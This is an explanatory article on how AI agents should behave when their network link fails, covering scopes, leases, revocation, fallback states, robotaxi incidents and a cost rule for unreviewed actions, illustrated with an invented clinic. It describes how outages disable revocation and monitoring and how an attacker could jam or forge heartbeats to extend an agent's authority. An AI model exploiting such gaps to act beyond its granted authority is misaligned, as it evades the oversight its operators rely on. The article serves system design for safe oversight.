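# AI agents working offline: pre-approved scopes of action and reconciliation when the connection returns

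## What an AI agent loses when its connection fails

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model trained to interpret and produce text, to carry out tasks for a person or an organisation. The model receives a goal and some information and proposes an action. Ordinary software performs the action through a tool, for example by sending an order to a supplier or changing a setting on a machine, and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. The most capable agents usually rely on models that run in a provider's data centre, according to *AgentStop* (2026), a study of the energy that agents use on consumer devices.

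The link is the connection between an agent and the people and central systems that direct it, such as a fibre line, mobile network, satellite channel or radio. An outage is a period when the link is absent or too poor to use, whatever the cause. A chatbot that loses its link stops responding and does little harm, but a robotaxi is still in traffic. Many agents can also keep acting through any equipment and local contacts still within reach, while nobody at head office can see or stop them.

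### Planned, accidental and hostile outages

Some outages are planned, such as when a satellite drops below the horizon on a known timetable or a technician takes a laptop into the field, and the operator has time to prepare. Accidental outages, caused by storms, power cuts and crashed servers, come without notice and last for an unknown time, so an agent's preparations have to be in place all the time. *Disconnected Operation in the Coda File System* (Kistler and Satyanarayanan, 1992) treats the two kinds as functionally the same and describes a single mechanism for both, while noting that users' expectations and cooperation differ between them.

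An attacker can cause an outage by jamming a radio or flooding a server with traffic. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (2012), warn that such a denial-of-service attack does not behave like a simple break in the network. One reason is that an attacker who controls the link can cut it just before head office withdraws a permission. An outage should also never widen what an agent may do, because an attacker could then jam the link to give the agent more freedom.

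A link can also work in only one direction. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) sorts deployments into five regimes, ranging from a permanent cloud connection to an air gap, where the system has no physical connection to outside networks and people carry all data across by hand. The regime closest to the air gap covers systems that receive updates through controlled channels, including gateways that pass data one way. An agent behind an inbound-only gateway can receive new prices or an order to stop, but it cannot ask a question or confirm that the order arrived. With an outbound-only link, staff can watch an agent make a mistake but cannot interrupt it.

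An agent cannot be sure even that an outage has started, because a delayed message looks the same as a lost one until it arrives. Its software therefore has to set a time limit, and will sometimes treat a slow network as an outage.

An invented charity runs three remote clinics, A, B and C. At each clinic, an agent manages the medicine refrigerator, the stock and small local purchases. The clinics share an emergency budget of 6,000 euros. Each agent has a scope, a signed, machine-readable statement of what the agent may do without asking, within what limits and until when. The scope lasts 48 hours from the last contact with head office. A storm brings down the mast near clinic A and cuts the clinic's link for 36 hours, so the scope still has 12 hours left when the link returns.

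### The five losses

An outage takes away the large remote model, fresh facts, human approval, revocation and outside monitoring.

Without the remote model, the agent must rely on whatever model fits on local hardware. According to *AgentStop*, ordinary phones, tablets and laptops have 2 to 16 gigabytes of memory, and high-end machines have up to 64. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, cuts its memory use by a factor of two to four with a small loss of quality. Still, *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) describes small models as considerably weaker than large ones, especially in tasks with many steps, which are the tasks people give to agents.

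Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested some of this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card, with the network off. They put 300 questions to models that could look up passages in a local document store. Models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) both included the expected answer 75% of the time, and the smaller one took less than half as long per answer. The larger model's answers were closer to the expected wording and wrong less often. A check on how well the retrieved passages fitted the question scored 0.97 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) at spotting questions on subjects outside the store, but only 0.68 when the store covered the subject and lacked the answer. At clinic A, the second kind would be a question about a medicine whose leaflet is on the device but does not mention the patient's condition. The models tested date from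 2024 and newer small models do better, but they still cannot look up information that is not on the device.

The facts an agent has stored can also go out of date while it is offline. Kistler and Satyanarayanan called the copies on a disconnected machine "second-class" because they stay useful only if they are regularly checked against the server's copy, and their quality can fall further the longer the machine is disconnected. Outdated facts matter because many permissions depend on a premise, a fact such as a price or a supplier's approved status. For example, Clinic A's agent may hold a list of approved suppliers that still includes one head office has since removed.

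A digital signature proves who issued a statement, but the statement may still be false or out of date. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested signed bundles of documents as a way to update offline devices, checking only the signature and file contents let six of nine attacks through. Further checks on version, expiry, withdrawal and compatibility stopped all six. However, a validly signed bundle with false content passed every check on the bundle, and the system then gave no correct answers to 30 questions it had previously answered correctly.

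Whether an offline agent can get human approval depends on where the approver is. If the person with authority over purchases is at head office, a request from clinic A goes unanswered for 36 hours. A nurse at the clinic can confirm that the refrigerator is warm, but she has no authority to approve a 900-euro repair.

Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission before it would have expired, fails more quietly. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, describes every digital access token as a cached copy of a permission that existed when the system issued it. If a central service insists that all agents confirm a revocation, one offline agent makes the process hang or fail open, meaning that actions continue although the check on them never took place. A lease, a permission that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it, puts a limit on the damage:

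unauthorised actions ≤ actions per unit of time × length of the lease

In Parakhin's simulation, an agent that made 100 calls per time step under a 60-step lease completed 6,000 unauthorised calls after the revocation. With a permission that covered only 50 calls before renewal, the number was 50, however fast the agent worked. The simulation is simple, and both results follow from arithmetic alone. An offline device cannot receive a revocation, but it can count hours and calls by itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal authority into agent systems, relies on the same fact. Under the proposal, a revocation stops a physical device once it arrives, and a device out of contact loses its authority at limits set beforehand. If head office withdraws clinic A's purchasing permission in the second hour of the outage, the agent can go on buying within its limits for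 another 34 hours.

Outside monitoring catches errors that nobody wrote a rule for. In *Disconnected but resilient*, a Google Cloud article from March, Meyer and Larmanjat (2026) imagine supervisors assessing an agent's "trust score" in real time, and its credentials being withdrawn instantly if, for example, it tries to export raw video instead of anonymised findings. Both the score and the withdrawal need a connection. In an experiment in *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026), a program that compared two independent sets of records on one computer found all eight actions that had bypassed the approval service, each within about 130 milliseconds. At clinic A, the same comparison with head office's records might have to wait a day and a half for the connection to return.

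### Falling back to a smaller model

Meyer and Larmanjat propose graceful degradation. While bandwidth allows, the agent uses a large model such as Google's Gemini for complex or unfamiliar problems. When the link breaks, the system switches to a smaller model on the device, such as Gemma, and passes it the task's context so that it can continue from the same point. A database on the device keeps that context available without the cloud. Battery-powered sensors, which cannot run even a small language model, use tiny models for simple jobs such as spotting an abnormal reading. They also recommend that an agent recognise when a sensor has stopped reporting, so that the model does not invent a reading.

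In another design, described in *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?*, a large cloud model writes a program for the whole task, and a small local model answers only the self-contained questions that come up while the program runs. This raised success rates by between 2.2 and 14.9 percentage points over programs without such help. The design's purpose was to keep private data on the device, but it also suits outages because the difficult planning can happen before the link fails. Some work, such as holding a refrigerator at 5 degrees, needs no language model. *Wactorz* (2026), a system for running agents on small networked devices, has a mode in which hand-written agents run without one.

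People already use AI systems offline. Le Fil IA's *Programmer depuis l'Himalaya avec un agent d'IA hors ligne* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the newsletter Latent Space, describes an engineer in the Himalayan foothills, where power and network cuts are routine. He downloads a 9-billion-parameter model to his laptop, switches off the internet and works with a coding agent that edits files and runs tests. In *AI in the Dark* (2026), a talk at the Devoxx Belgium conference, Gheorghe-Roman presented an AI service that runs in production in an air-gapped defence environment and calls its tools offline. She stressed the need for human oversight there. Tucker's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026) reported in July that the US Marines are looking at networks that keep AI tools working when the cloud is unavailable.

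Unlike clinic A, the engineer in the Himalayas can still answer his agent's requests for permission, because he is at the keyboard.

A local model lets an agent keep reasoning when the connection fails, but it does not give the agent authority to act. Even if Clinic A had a model on site as good as any in a data centre, its agent could not get current instructions, ask anyone to approve an exception or receive a revocation. Meyer and Larmanjat require that a misbehaving agent can be halted in a disconnected environment, but they do not explain how the order would reach it. They do recommend fixed safety interlocks between the model and its tools, which work without a link. *Faramesh* (2026) is a design for software that checks each action before an agent can carry it out. By default, if the agent loses contact with the checking service, the action waits or fails. Any authority the agent has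 during an outage must have been granted before the outage began.

### Refusing actions or letting records diverge

How much authority to grant an agent in advance is partly a question about copies of data, which computer scientists have studied for decades. Suppose the charity's regional store holds ten boxes of insulin, and the copies of the stock record at head office and on clinic A's device both show ten. The link fails, and head office reserves six boxes for clinic B. Then clinic A needs eight. If its agent reserves them, the two copies diverge and the charity has promised fourteen boxes when it has only ten. If its agent refuses, no box is promised twice, but clinic A goes without, even if head office had reserved nothing.

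While the link is down, clinic A cannot tell whether head office has reserved six boxes or none, however long it waits. This is the core of Gilbert and Lynch's proof of the CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed as a conjecture in 2000. CAP stands for consistency (every answer is correct), availability (every request gets an answer) and partition tolerance (the system copes with breaks in the network). When messages can get lost, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability.

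The choice can differ between parts of a system. Gilbert and Lynch point out that an online shop can answer a query from old data while requiring current data for a purchase. They also describe an airline that can sell seats from a slightly out-of-date record while the plane is nearly empty, but needs fresher data as it fills. The choice doesn't arise for the temperature of clinic A's refrigerator, because the only reading that matters is on site.

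Salas argues that AI agents should generally not be allowed to carry out actions while disconnected. An agent may keep working and queue its proposals, but only a central service can turn a proposal into a payment or a message. When the link returns, the service rejects any proposal whose underlying facts or rules have changed, and the agent starts that work again. Letting agents act on stored authority, he writes, "trades a visible outage for silent institutional divergence". He accepts exceptions where work must continue offline, and he tested their effects. With accurate clocks, local gateways completed 60 actions, none of which rested on outdated rules. When one clock drifted beyond its stated margin, a gateway that relied on time alone acted 26 milliseconds too early. The error was tiny, but it shows that any time limit depends on the accuracy of the device's clock.

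Salas is thinking of banks and large enterprises, which can keep pauses short by buying spare servers and backup connections. His rule works better for clinic A's purchases than for its refrigerator, where a 36-hour pause could spoil the medicines.

### Locking first or reconciling later

The two answers are called pessimistic and optimistic replication. Under the pessimistic approach, a machine locks a record before it disconnects and holds the lock until it returns, which prevents conflicting changes. Clinic A would lock the insulin record, and clinic B could not reserve any insulin for 36 hours. If the outage is accidental, the machine may not have time to take the lock. Leases, which are locks that expire after a set time, shorten the wait for everyone else. But Kistler and Satyanarayanan object that a disconnected machine loses access when its lease expires, even if nobody else wants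 the record, and has to discard its changes.

The optimistic approach lets every machine keep writing and deals with conflicts afterwards. Kistler and Satyanarayanan chose it for Coda, a file system they helped develop at Carnegie Mellon University. While a computer was connected, Coda stored copies of the files its user was likely to need. It selected them using recent activity and a list of priorities, and reviewed the selection every ten minutes. During a disconnection, it worked from those copies and logged each change. When the connection returned, it replayed the log to the servers, which checked every change again because Coda's designers trusted the servers but not users' machines. If two people had changed the same file, Coda stopped the replay and saved the log for a person to sort out.

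*Experience with Disconnected Operation in a Mobile Computing Environment* (Satyanarayanan, Kistler and colleagues, 1993) confirmed that working offline was practical after about two years of real use. Users spent one to two days at a time disconnected, and reconnecting took about a minute. To estimate how often conflicts would arise among more people, the team recorded a year of changes by over 400 users of an older system. More than 99% of the changes came from the person who had made the previous change to the same file or directory, and the chance of two people changing the same one within a day was at most 0.75%.

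Those results depend on people rarely changing the same thing at once, and Coda's designers said it was not for applications in which many users make small changes to the same data. The results also depend on mistakes being easy to undo. A user can restore an old version of a file, but a supplier may not return a payment. Coda's method works well for Clinic A's refrigerator log, which only one agent writes, but not for the emergency budget, because three agents can spend from it at the same time.

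## Choosing whether the agent stops, holds or carries on

Before an agent goes into service, its designers have to choose a fallback state, which it enters when it cannot continue normally. The agent must first detect that it has lost its connection. Then a car can park, a drone can hover or fly home, and a purchasing agent can hold its orders until someone at head office can see them.

### Detecting an outage

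A common method is the heartbeat, a short message that the device sends at regular intervals and the central system answers. If no answer arrives within a set time, called the timeout, the device counts a miss. After a certain number of misses in a row, it declares an outage.

Suppose that clinic A's agent, in the invented charity, sends a heartbeat every minute, and that the mobile network loses 2% of them at random even on a good day. An agent that declared an outage after one miss would raise about 29 false alarms a day. If it waited for three misses in a row, it would raise about one every three months, but it would take around three minutes to notice a real outage. If p is the share of heartbeats that go missing on a working link and k is the number of misses required:

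chance of a false alarm at any one heartbeat ≈ p^k

time needed to notice a real outage ≈ k × interval between heartbeats

Real links usually perform worse than this because losses come in bursts, such as when rain weakens a signal for ten minutes. Designers need to measure how long bursts last on the actual link and set the limit above that.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback state. If clinic A's agent wrongly decides that it is offline, it may hold an order for a few minutes, while a robotaxi that makes the same mistake blocks a lane if its fallback is to stop. An agent can limit this harm by responding in stages. After the first missed answer, it puts off new actions that would need supervision, and it enters the fallback state only after a longer silence. It should also wait for several answers in a row before it returns to normal, or a weak link will make it switch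 back and forth.

Head office also stops receiving heartbeats, but it cannot tell whether the mast or the device has failed, so it has to assume that clinic A's agent is still buying supplies until the scope runs out. The 48 hours run from the last contact, so slow detection of an outage does not extend the agent's authority. An attacker who imitated head office could extend it by sending forged answers that hide the outage from the agent. A signature and a single-use number on every answer prevent this.

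The heartbeat should also go all the way to the system that handles approvals and revocations. An answer from the mast shows that the radio works, but head office's server may have crashed. Even if the approval system answers every heartbeat within a second, a request for approval may wait an hour for a person to read it. The agent needs a separate timeout for these requests, because an approval that comes too late is useless.

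### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights along major roads. The robotaxi company Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars drive themselves, but when one cannot determine how to proceed, it contacts a remote worker, who can advise it on the safest action but does not steer it.

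Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car also asked a remote worker to confirm its choice. With so many lights out at once, these requests spiked and a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

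A fleet can get stuck this way even when every car, connection and remote worker is working normally. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 cars share a remote team that can answer 50 questions a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks once every 100 minutes, so the team gets 10 questions a minute. In a blackout, each car needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving. The team can reach each car only once every 20 minutes, so each car drives for 10 minutes and then waits for 10. At any moment about 500 cars are standing still.

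Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that poor handling of the queue can make the delays even longer. He also noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and self-driving experts at first suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote team. Smith speculated that this had happened, or that the remote workers could reach the cars but the software rejected all their suggestions. Waymo blamed the backlog and did not mention a lost connection. It also directed the fleet to pull over and park, which would have required a working link to the cars that did so. The evidence therefore points to overloaded staff more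 than to a broken link, but it all comes from Waymo, which did not say how many cars stalled or how long they waited.

Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Tow truck operators told reporters they had spent hours removing its cars. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had heard that the company's cars were blocking some emergency vehicles and had called its chief executive to get the Waymos off the road.

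Waymo then began updating the whole fleet so that cars have information about regional power cuts and can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures, work more closely with the city and update its training for first responders. The software change moves some decisions from the remote team to the car, under rules the company sets beforehand. This is the right direction for any agent that may lose its connection. But Waymo did not explain how a car would learn of a power cut that had also taken down the mobile network.

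### The Wuhan failure

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. They had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move. A traffic police officer said in a video quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) that at least 100 cars had stopped. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some passengers were in the cars for nearly two hours. The police said nobody was injured.

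The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars' software, in Baidu's central servers or in the connection between them. The investigation was still open when Reuters reported on 1 April. The police did not say that the cars had lost their connection, so the incident is not evidence of how Apollo Go's cars behave in an outage. It does show what happens when a fleet responds to a fault by stopping wherever the cars are.

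Later in April, China suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves in certain conditions without needing a person ready to take over. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the government also told local authorities to strengthen safety reviews and barred companies from expanding or starting new test projects. The pause also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars were not involved in the incident.

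### What makes a fallback state safe

Stopping is not always safe. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot complete its trip. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set minimum requirements for this state. On his reading, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help belongs in level 4. If it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

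The same distinction applies to agents that don't control vehicles. Suppose clinic A's agent is defrosting the medicine refrigerator when the link fails. If it stops at once, the cooling stays off and the medicines warm up. Before holding, it should either finish defrosting or cancel it and turn the cooling back on. For any task with several steps, designers need to mark the points where the agent can safely stop and make sure it can reach the next one without help.

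Another option is to do what many consumer drones do when they lose the controller's signal, which is to fly back to their take-off point and land. The pilot knows where the drone is going and can clear the landing area. An agent's fallback state should be just as easy to predict, so that people who have lost contact with it can plan around it. The drone's return flight can still go wrong, for example if the battery is low or a building is in the way, so the pilot has to check the route and height before take-off.

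A fallback that is harmless for one machine can be harmful when a hundred adopt it together. Machines in a fleet often share software, servers and surroundings, so they tend to fail at the same time. If each of the charity's three agents lost its link on one day in 100, independently of the others, all three would be offline together on one day in a million. If they all depend instead on one head-office server that fails on one day in 100, they will all be offline on that day. Each might then buy extra medicine from the same wholesaler, although no single agent's order would be unusual. Designers should ask what would happen if every agent entered its fallback state in the same minute.

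People near a stopped machine often have to deal with much of the trouble it causes. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the development and operation of automated vehicles. He and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and situations where remote assistants or the crews sent to retrieve cars are overwhelmed. They want local officials to take part, because they are often well informed but have little power over the companies. At clinic A the person nearby is the nurse, who needs a switch she can use and a printed page explaining what the agent will and will not do offline.

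### Weapons that lose contact with their operators

US weapons policy once contained an explicit rule for lost links. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) applied it to semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that a human operator has selected. If such a weapon was part of an uncrewed vehicle, it had to be designed so that, in the event of "degraded or lost communications", it would not choose and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The wording allowed the weapon to complete an attack on a target that a person had chosen before the link failed. Senior officials could also approve weapons that fell outside the rule.

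The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) cancelled the 2012 directive and does not repeat that sentence. The new directive still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets selected by an operator. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when the link failed would therefore count as autonomous. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, although some defensive and non-lethal systems are exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

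The closest the 2023 text comes to a lost-link rule is its requirement that weapons complete an attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match what commanders and operators intended. If they cannot, they "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before going on. No input can arrive while the link is down, so a weapon that reaches one of these limits has to break off, but it does not have to stop before then merely because it has lost contact.

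Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area was new. He concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also points out that testing now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons work as expected, rather than "ensure" that they do. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects to that softer wording and to the deletion of several references to "control". A defence official told civil society groups at a briefing that the term "control" had raised questions about how it differs from judgment. Neither Scharre nor Human Rights Watch discusses the missing sentence about lost communications.

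A newer version may have replaced the 2023 directive. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September.

The cancelled sentence is still a useful model for other agents, because it separates finishing a task from choosing a new one. Under a similar rule, clinic A's agent could complete an order that head office had approved before the storm, but could not pick a new supplier. Both versions of the directive also limit how long an attack may take, and the 2023 text adds a limit on area. Such limits matter for other agents too, because an approval can become outdated while the agent is carrying it out.

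### Arguments for stopping and for carrying on

One argument for stopping by default is that nobody can see a disconnected agent's mistakes, so it may repeat one until the link returns. A stopped agent makes no new mistakes, and its designers have fewer behaviours to test. Much office work can also wait. An order that goes out 36 hours late is usually still useful, while a payment to the wrong supplier may be impossible to recover. Salas's rule that disconnected agents should queue their proposals rests on a similar comparison.

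One argument against stopping is that it has consequences too, as the passengers in Wuhan found. Another is that it lets an attacker disable the agent by cutting its connection. CSIS describes this problem in the war in Ukraine, where most drones depend on a continuous link to a human operator. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course. CSIS urges the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now, arguing that Russia is already learning from its own systems in combat. The drone failures are good evidence that depending on a link is a weakness, but they don't show that a machine would choose its targets well alone. CSIS acknowledges that no one has yet fielded a weapon with full autonomy on board.

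Carrying on makes most sense when people depend on the work and the agent can get the facts it needs on site. The San Francisco blackout gives some support for this, because the confirmations caused delays that the cars might have avoided by relying on their own rules. But Waymo did not report how many of the 7,000 crossings involved a remote worker, so the figure does not show how well the cars would have done without one.

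The main objection to carrying on is that outages tend to come with unusual conditions. In San Francisco, one power failure put out the traffic lights and damaged the mobile network, so the cars faced harder junctions just as remote help became less reliable. The storm that brings down clinic A's mast may also flood the road to its usual supplier. So the agent's instructions are most likely to be wrong when nobody can correct them, and testing in ordinary weather will not reveal this.

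One agent may do several jobs that differ in how much harm a pause would cause, so no single default suits all of them. It is better for operators to choose a fallback for each job by comparing the harm from stopping with the harm from continuing over the longest outage they expect. The right choice may change during an outage. A clinic can easily put off buying dressings for a day, but after a week it may have none left. The agent's information also becomes more outdated over that time, so a longer outage is not in itself a reason to give the agent more freedom, though it may be a reason to send a person.

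For the invented clinics, the choices might look like this:

| Job | When the link fails | If the scope expires after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | The agent keeps the temperature within its set range | A simple thermostat takes over and holds the last safe setting |
| Stock | The agent records what staff use, but holds transfers to other clinics | The agent keeps recording and still holds transfers |
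| Purchases | The agent makes only the purchases its scope allows, and holds the rest | The agent stops buying, and staff follow a written emergency procedure |

The last column matters because things can go wrong a second time when a permission expires. If the agent shut down after 48 hours, a rule meant to limit spending could stop the refrigerator from cooling. The thermostat can run without head office's approval. Clinic A's outage ends after 36 hours, before the permission expires, but a slightly worse storm would keep the clinic offline past 48 hours.

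If head office's server failed instead of the mast, all three scopes would expire at about the same time. The charity could give the clinics different expiry times within the 48-hour maximum, so staff would not have to take over purchasing at all three at once. The agents should also spread out their messages when the server comes back, since staff will already have a backlog of decisions to review.

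## Sorting actions by whether they may be taken without review

Even with a fallback for each job, designers need to decide before an outage which individual actions the agent may take alone. Clinic A's agent could buy a box of dressings or renew a year-long supply contract. Both are purchases, but a mistake over the dressings costs a few euros and a mistake over the contract could cost thousands.

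### Five tests

For each action, designers can ask:

1. Can someone undo it?
2. Is there a limit to what it could cost if it is wrong?
3. Does it depend on facts that may have changed since the link failed?
4. Could it bind or harm anyone else?
5. What does waiting cost?

Many actions are only partly reversible. *POLAR* (2026), a system for assessing an agent's actions before they run, distinguishes between actions that have an exact opposite, actions that can be undone only while some condition holds, and actions that can be offset at a loss. Actions that use something up or have effects outside the system score zero for reversibility. The conditions matter most during an outage. If a supplier accepts cancellations for 24 hours, a mistaken order is normally easy to undo, but in a 36-hour outage nobody at head office may see the order until it is too late to cancel.

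Designers can't rely on a tool's own label to show whether its effects are reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools for reversibility on a five-level scale. Agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI to other software. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 had built-in labels that disagreed with the ratings. The ratings are uncertain too: an AI-assisted reviewer approved 148 ratings, and only 75 of them matched the originals. Even so, in recorded runs, a guard based on the scale held the relevant action for approval in all 29 cases where the researchers could link an attack to a particular action. A simpler rule that separated reading from writing caught 18. The guard added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs.

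Their rules also depend on the values an agent passes to a tool, because the same command can set a refrigerator to 5 degrees or 25 degrees. In their experiments with files, databases and browsers, recovery depended on whether a copy of the earlier state existed and on what had changed since. A long outage allows more time for such changes.

The possible loss includes whatever follows from the action. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step can limit which corrections are possible later. If clinic A's agent miscounts the insulin and overwrites the old count, every later order may be wrong. Obligations to other people can also make an action hard to reverse. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that this may happen when a change leads to a contract or a sale.

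Changed facts are mainly a problem when someone else holds them, as head office does with a supplier's approved status.

To judge how much harm waiting would do, designers need to know how soon a decision is needed and how soon a person could make it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI that builds, defends and tests software, compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for a review. During an outage, the review time must also include the wait for the connection to return. If medicines spoil after four hours and the link returns after 36, even a five-minute review comes too late. The paper uses five criteria and ranks reversibility highest, because it "converts an error into a cost". Its other criteria include whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker can influence the action's inputs, both of which affect how likely the action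 is to be wrong.

### Comparing delay with error

The answers can feed a simple rule. Let W be the cost of waiting until a person can decide, p the chance that the action is wrong, and L the loss that remains after people have corrected what they can. Acting now then has an expected cost of p × L, and waiting has a cost of W. The agent may act offline only if:

W > p × L, and L is no higher than a fixed cap

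W is an average that includes cases where the action would have been wrong and waiting would have done no harm. The rule also assumes that a reviewer would catch every mistake. If reviewers catch only a share c, waiting prevents an expected loss of c × p × L, so the simple rule is slightly biased towards waiting.

American negligence law has a similar test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an injury multiplied by its size. For an offline agent, waiting is the precaution and W is its burden. Hand added that the danger varies with place and time and is greater when a storm threatens. An estimate of p based on calm weather may therefore be too low for clinic A.

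Recent work on AI agents contains similar rules. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), an agent proceeds only if the expected loss is no greater than the loss from abstaining and is below a fixed threshold, and the chance of a loss above that threshold is small. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also sets a separate limit on the chance of a severe loss. These limits would allow a potentially disastrous action if someone estimated the chance of disaster as low enough. A cap on L is cruder, but it doesn't require anyone to know whether that chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

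By contrast, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that does not account for the harm of waiting. The agent refers a decision to a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit. This is sensible when a person can answer within minutes. During a long outage, it would stop an agent from taking a small irreversible step, such as using up a cooling pack, to save an entire stock of medicine.

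### Two cases at the clinic

Suppose the invented charity caps L at 1,000 euros per action. During the outage, clinic A's main refrigerator starts to warm. The agent can switch on the backup refrigerator and tell the nurse to move the vaccines, a step that normally needs head office's approval. The same day, a supply contract comes up for renewal.

| Test | Moving the vaccines | Renewing the contract |
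|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, the nurse can move them back | Only if the supplier agrees |
| What is the loss after correction (L)? | 200 euros, for staff time and a few spoiled doses | 20,000 euros still owed to the supplier |
| Could the facts have changed? | The temperature is measurable on site | Head office may have chosen another supplier |
| Could it bind or harm others? | Unlikely | It binds the charity |
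| What does waiting cost (W)? | 4,000 euros of spoiled vaccines | 50 euros in higher prices |
| What is the chance of a mistake (p)? | 0.02, mainly from a faulty sensor | 0.05 |

For the vaccines, p × L is 0.02 × 200, or 4 euros. Waiting costs 1,000 times as much, and L is below the cap, so the agent should act. For the contract renewal, p × L is 0.05 × 20,000, or 1,000 euros, while waiting costs only 50 euros. L is also 20 times the cap, so it fails both conditions.

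The estimates for the vaccines don't need to be exact. If the alarm were false half the time, the expected loss from moving them would rise to 100 euros, while waiting would still cost about 2,000 euros on average. For the contract, the agent would meet the first condition only if p were below W ÷ L, which is 0.0025, or one mistake in 400 renewals. The charity would need about 1,200 renewals without a mistake to be 95% confident of that. No small charity will ever have such a record, so it can decide about the contract without working out whether p is 0.05 or 0.01.

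Designers can write the results into the scope, so that the agent only has to recognise which case it is in.

### Where the rule fails

Designers often estimate p from past results, in which people may already have corrected some of the agent's mistakes. Azevedo (2026) calls this masking in *Minimal Oversight*. In his example, an agent is right about 67% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so about 90% of the finished work is right. Someone looking only at the finished work would estimate p at 0.10, but the agent's error rate without the reviewer is about 0.33. The figures are illustrative, but masking always makes an agent look safer than it is. To avoid this, the charity should record what each agent proposed before anyone changed it.

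Past results also come mostly from ordinary days. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI systems can handle the kinds of variation in their training data, but infrastructure crises bring surprises and chains of failures that go beyond it. They would let machines handle routine operation and very fast physical responses, such as balancing an electricity grid. In a crisis, they would have people set the goals and limits, and the AI work only within them. A scope written before the crisis is one way to do this, although it cannot cover every surprise.

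Mistakes can also build on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the expected harm from each unreviewed action as h × (1 + βa), where h is the basic harm, a is the share of actions that go unreviewed and β measures how far errors spread. In its example, the basic harm is a third of the cost of a review, and total cost is lowest when about a fifth of actions are reviewed. An outage raises the unreviewed share to 100%, which in the same example makes the expected harm per action more than twice the basic harm. Sorting actions one at a time doesn't account for this effect or for the combined loss. Twenty actions that could each lose 900 euros all fall below the charity's cap, but together they could lose 18,000 euros, so the scope also needs a limit on the combined loss.

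An average loss can look small even when a rare disaster is possible. If an action has one chance in 10,000 of causing a loss of 1 million euros, p × L is only 100 euros, and the action could meet the first condition by saving 150 euros. The cap would stop it only if the designers had thought of the disaster. Designers should therefore compare the cap with the worst loss they can reasonably foresee, and use the average loss for p × L. Even in the vaccine case, if the alarm is false and the backup refrigerator is broken, the move itself could spoil all 4,000 euros of stock. Designers could make that loss much less likely by requiring the backup to hold the right temperature for half an hour before the nurse moves anything.

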